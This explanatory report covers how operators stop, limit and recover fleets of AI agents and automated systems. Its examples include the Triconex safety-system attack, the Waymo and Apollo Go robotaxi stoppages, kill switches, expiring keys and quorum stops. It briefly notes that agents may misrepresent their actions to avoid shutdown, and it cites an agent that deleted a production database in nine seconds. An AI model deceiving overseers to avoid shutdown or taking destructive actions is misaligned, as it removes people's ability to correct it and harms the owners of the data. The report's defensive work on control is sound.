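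MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes an attack in which a plant's safety system shut itself and the plant down after a check on its controllers' program code failed. That shutdown led investigators to the malware. The designers had set the controllers to stop whenever their code was in doubt, which kept the plant safe but halted production. If the attackers' changes had passed the check, the controllers might have stayed in service and then failed to act in an emergency.

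Two ordinary precautions could have kept the attackers out. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers have a key switch that an intruder can't turn remotely, even with every password in the company. When the switch is in the "run" position, the controllers don't accept program changes. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites the security company Dragos, which reported that the key was in the "program" position during the attack. The plant had also connected its safety system to the operations network, against accepted practice.

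Schneider advised customers to remove the key and lock it away after each change, and to isolate the safety network from the rest of the plant. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the key is in the program position. An alarm helps because these switches fail when someone finishing maintenance forgets to turn the key back, which is easy to do.

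Government advice in 2026 still relies on such switches. Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code* reproduces a US alert that advises owners of Rockwell Automation's programmable logic controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position. Someone then has to walk to the controller before each legitimate change, which is a minor inconvenience for a controller that rarely changes but a serious burden for software that changes every week.

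### What a safe state means for an agent

Engineers can fit a valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails, but an agent has no single state that is safe for every task. The operator has to choose one based on the task and the reason for intervening.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The agent may be compromised | Half-finished work |
| Finish the current step, then stop | The fault is elsewhere and the agent is still trustworthy | A compromised agent completes a harmful step |
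| Read only | The agent's advice is useful but its actions are in doubt | It can still leak data or mislead people |
| Hand over to older automation or people | The work has to continue | The old system may be out of date, or staff too few |

Operators can make sudden stops safer by changing the order of an agent's work. Suppose an agent moves 500 customer records to a new database. If it deletes each record before writing the new copy, a stop between the two steps loses that record. If it copies all 500, checks them and only then deletes the originals, a stop at any point leaves at worst some duplicates. Operators can then safely halt the agent immediately, even if they don't know what it was doing.

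Limiting an agent to read-only access won't stop a backdoor from leaking customer data, because the agent only needs to read the data and send it out. The operator would also have to block the agent's outgoing connections. Read-only access works better after a faulty update that makes an agent careless with files.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends fail-safe defaults, so that an agent stops and refers the problem to a person whenever the situation is uncertain. It also recommends that agents keep some functions running when others fail, and that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The automatic restriction matters most in a compromise, because an agent controlled by an intruder may not report uncertainty. The directorate also warns that agents may misrepresent what they are doing to avoid being shut down. The software around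 the agent should therefore enforce a stop without relying on the model to comply.

CISA and its partners ask more of industrial plants, where any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. The plant should set safety and performance thresholds below which the process reverts. Staff should also update their existing safety and emergency procedures to cover failures of the AI system, including how to bypass or replace it. A plant that added AI to a working control system can keep the old system ready, but a company that designed its invoicing around agents from the start may have nothing to revert to.

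Thresholds bring false alarms, which CISA warns can cause needless downtime and distract staff. If software checks 2,000 agents every hour and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 48 false alarms a day. Pausing only the flagged agent each time disrupts little work, but pausing the whole fleet each time would make it useless. An operator might pause the fleet only if 20 agents trigger alarms in the same hour, since unrelated false alarms would almost never produce that many.

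Referring problems to people also works better for one agent than for many at the same time. Suppose a bad update makes all 2,000 agents stop and ask for help. Ten reviewers who each need five minutes per case would clear 120 cases an hour, and the last agent would wait almost 17 hours. Robotaxis in San Francisco had a similar problem.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer.

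That caution makes sense when one car meets one broken light, but by about 5 p.m. so many cars were sending requests that remote workers fell behind, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest manually. Waymo notes that not every stop happened at a dark light or blocked traffic.

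*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

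Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents and believes there were more. The city also concedes that it can't always separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Even so, dispatch records document the delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crews, so the evidence of harm doesn't depend on the totals.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Refusing new passengers did not move the cars that were already stuck. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo later directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves, which was closer to a safe state than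 stopping in the road.

The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in the number of help requests its cars send about dark traffic lights. It can also tell all its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the head of the city's emergency department, who complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

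A similar stoppage followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, Firstpost reports. Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and puts the city's fleet at over 1,000 in late 2024. Police reported no injuries, but according to Gioino some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, including on elevated roads.

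Police called it a "system failure". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and followed a rule to stop where they were. Baidu hasn't confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the company had still not published the cause when service partly returned in August. It also says that, according to a passenger, a customer service worker blamed a network fault, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

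China suspended new permits for driverless cars after the stoppage and had begun issuing them again by July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft national standard from June would require cars to handle a lost connection safely using only their own systems. The wind turbines that lost their Viasat link already worked this way and kept turning.

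Reaching a safe state can also require resources held in reserve. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. A car can't pull over with an empty battery. Similarly, an agent that has used up its budget of model requests can't finish or undo a half-done transfer, so an operator should reserve part of the budget for cleaning up.

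None of these stoppages was an attack, and stopping was probably the right choice for many of the individual cars. The harm came from many cars stopping at once where people needed to pass. An attacker who could cut a fleet's connection or send it a stop command might cause the same harm without taking over any vehicle.

### Who can stop a fleet

In May 2026 the business software company ServiceNow announced a control that can stop any agent in a customer's company with one action. According to *AI Agent Security Weekly* (mrdecentralize, 2026), the control withdraws the agent's permissions, deactivates it, opens an urgent incident report and records what happened. ServiceNow planned a general release for August. The newsletter connects the product with an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds.

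Companies could already halt an agent by canceling its keys or turning off the machine it ran on, so the newsletter goes too far when it says they previously had no reliable way to do so. Many did lack a single control that worked across products from different vendors. But no person could have noticed the deletion at PocketOS and stopped it within nine seconds, so an irreversible action like this one still needs a check beforehand.

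The newsletter also suggests sending a stop while an agent is working to test whether the agent completes its action anyway. How long a stop takes to arrive depends on how it is sent. Claude Code fetches its managed settings once an hour, so a stop that an administrator sends as a settings change could take up to an hour to reach every agent.

An intruder who controls the normal console may also be able to block a stop command sent through it, or start the agents again. Cancelling the agents' access at the services they use avoids this. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token in August 2025, the thieves lost the access those tokens gave them, whether or not they still controlled Drift's own systems. The company should therefore be able to cancel its agents' keys from an account that the console can't change.

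Several parties may hold a stop command. In the earlier example of five companies, each can stop its own 2,000 agents, while Anthropic could refuse requests from all 10,000. That would be valuable after a bad model update, because Anthropic could act before the five companies had each worked out what was wrong. But a central stop is also a shared channel, so an intruder at Anthropic could use it to halt all five competitors at once.

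Safety engineers face the same choice between a shutdown system that may fail to act and one that may act without cause. They often use several controls and decide how many must be activated to trigger a shutdown. Suppose each control has a 1% chance of failing when the operator needs it, and a 1% chance each year that someone misuses it or activates it by accident.

| Who can stop the fleet | Chance that the stop fails when needed | Chance of a false stop in a year |
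|---|---|---|
| One control | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two controls | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two controls together | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three controls | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three people to agree on a stop looks best only if their controls are independent. If all three log in through the same service, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of taking over that service in a year, the chance of a false stop that year rises to at least 0.5%. Waiting for a second person also takes time, and when agents are sending money to a thief, that delay might matter more than a false stop.

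An operator can require more approval for larger stops. It could let one person on duty stop a single zone immediately but require two people to stop the whole fleet. Restarting should need more approval than stopping, because a mistaken stop usually loses some hours of work, while a mistaken restart can give an intruder control of the agents again. For agents that keep a telephone network running, as in Telstra's trial, a mistaken stop could be just as serious, so the operator should plan a handover instead.

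### Timers, local limits and physical switches

A stop command works only if it arrives. A loss-of-signal timer instead stops a device or agent unless it regularly receives a signal to continue, so an attacker can't defeat it by blocking messages. But a network failure also stops everything. If the Chinese news report is right, this kind of rule left cars standing on Wuhan's elevated roads.

Keys that expire can serve as timers, cutting off an agent's access unless it renews its key. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends short-lived credentials that expire when a job is finished. If each key lasts an hour and agents renew it after 30 minutes, the service that issues keys can fail for 20 minutes without stopping any agent. If the operator suspects a compromise and refuses all renewals, every agent loses access within an hour. With ten-minute keys that agents renew after five minutes,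 a compromised agent would lose access within ten minutes, but the same 20-minute failure would stop the whole fleet.

How long an agent's key should last depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can transfer money should probably have a key that lasts minutes, while one that summarises public documents could have a key that lasts a day. Expiry gives no protection against an intruder who controls the service that renews the keys, because the intruder can keep renewing them.

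Local limits that the console can't change, such as a bank's cap on payments, work without a signal. But they have to cover the whole fleet as well as each agent. A limit of $1,000 per agent per day still lets 2,000 compromised agents spend $2 million a day. If the bank also caps the company's total at $50,000 a day, the daily loss can't exceed that amount. An attacker could use up the cap to block genuine payments, so the company needs another way to make urgent ones.

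Physical switches are the hardest to attack remotely but the least convenient to use. An operator that runs open weights on its own machines can unplug those machines. A customer of a hosted model can't switch off the vendor's computers, but it can cut its own agents' connections. Following the example of the Triconex key, the software could also refuse to widen any agent's permissions unless an administrator inserts and touches a hardware security key. Like the key at the petrochemical plant, this key protects nothing if someone leaves it in place, so the software should raise an alarm when it stays connected.

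These measures cover different failures, so it makes sense to combine them. An operator might give payment agents access keys that expire after ten minutes, have the bank cap their total spending, and require a hardware key to raise either limit. An intruder in the console could then misdirect the agents for a while, but couldn't extend their access indefinitely or remove the cap on losses.

### Recovering control

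Published recovery times vary from hours to months, mostly according to whether staff could make repairs centrally.

| Case | First effective measure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Engineers operated substations by hand | Power back within six hours, control systems still limited in March 2016 |
| Viasat's wind farm customers, 2022 | New modems and visits to sites | Over 95% of turbines back online after 54 days |
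| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors back after ten days |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | System prompt changed about three days after the update began | Old version restored about a day later |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | All tokens revoked 12 days after the thefts began | Customers still had to replace any other keys that had been exposed |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Service suspended about an hour after requests surged | Most areas served again the next day |
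| Apollo Go in Wuhan, 2026 | Service suspended the next day | Partial service after about four months |

The times in the table measure different things. Apollo Go's four months included an official investigation, though a technician could presumably have moved each car within hours. An operator can still use the table to set a recovery target. A day is realistic if the agents can receive a repair over the network, but recovery may take weeks if an update has damaged the machines they run on.

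After stopping suspect agents, the operator should save the records an investigator will need, as long as this doesn't prolong serious harm. Then it has to replace the keys before restoring the agents, using a computer and an account that the intruder hasn't accessed. Otherwise, an intruder with a copied key can get back in. The operator should also cancel any new keys that the agents or malware requested during the attack, like those in the Agent Framework case.

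How quickly a company can cancel stolen keys depends largely on preparation. Victims of the Nx attack were slow to cancel their leaked tokens. A company that keeps a list of every agent's keys and the services that issued them can cancel the keys in minutes. Without such a list, staff have to search through settings and ask colleagues while the thief is already using the keys.

The next step is to restore a known-good version, but it can be hard to tell which version was good. The altered M.E.Doc and SolarWinds updates circulated for months before anyone noticed, so a company that keeps only 30 days of backups could restore a compromised version. Old prompts, settings and skills take up little space, so there is little reason to delete them within a year. Agents' memories are harder to restore, because going back three months also removes the genuine entries added since then.

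Someone then has to find out what the agents did while they were compromised. If 2,000 agents each carried out 20 tasks a day for three days, checking all 120,000 tasks at one minute each would take 2,000 hours. If only 2% of the tasks moved money, deleted data or sent something outside the company, five people could check those first in a day, working eight hours each. A company can do this only if its logs show which tasks did these things and the agents couldn't alter the logs.

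Restarting in stages protects against a mistake in the recovery. Apollo Go first returned to outlying districts of Wuhan, where traffic is lighter. An agent operator could likewise restart its lowest-risk zone with new keys, watch it for a day, and restore access to payments last.

Until then, people or older software have to do the essential work. CISA warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, which is partly why it values human involvement in routine decisions. A company could have its staff process one day's invoices by hand each month, with the agents' access turned off. The reasoning behind λT/2 applies to this drill as it does to a valve. If the manual procedure stops working at a random time between yearly drills, perhaps because a password has changed or the last person who knew the steps has left, it will stay broken for an average of six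 months before anyone finds out. With monthly drills, the average is about two weeks.
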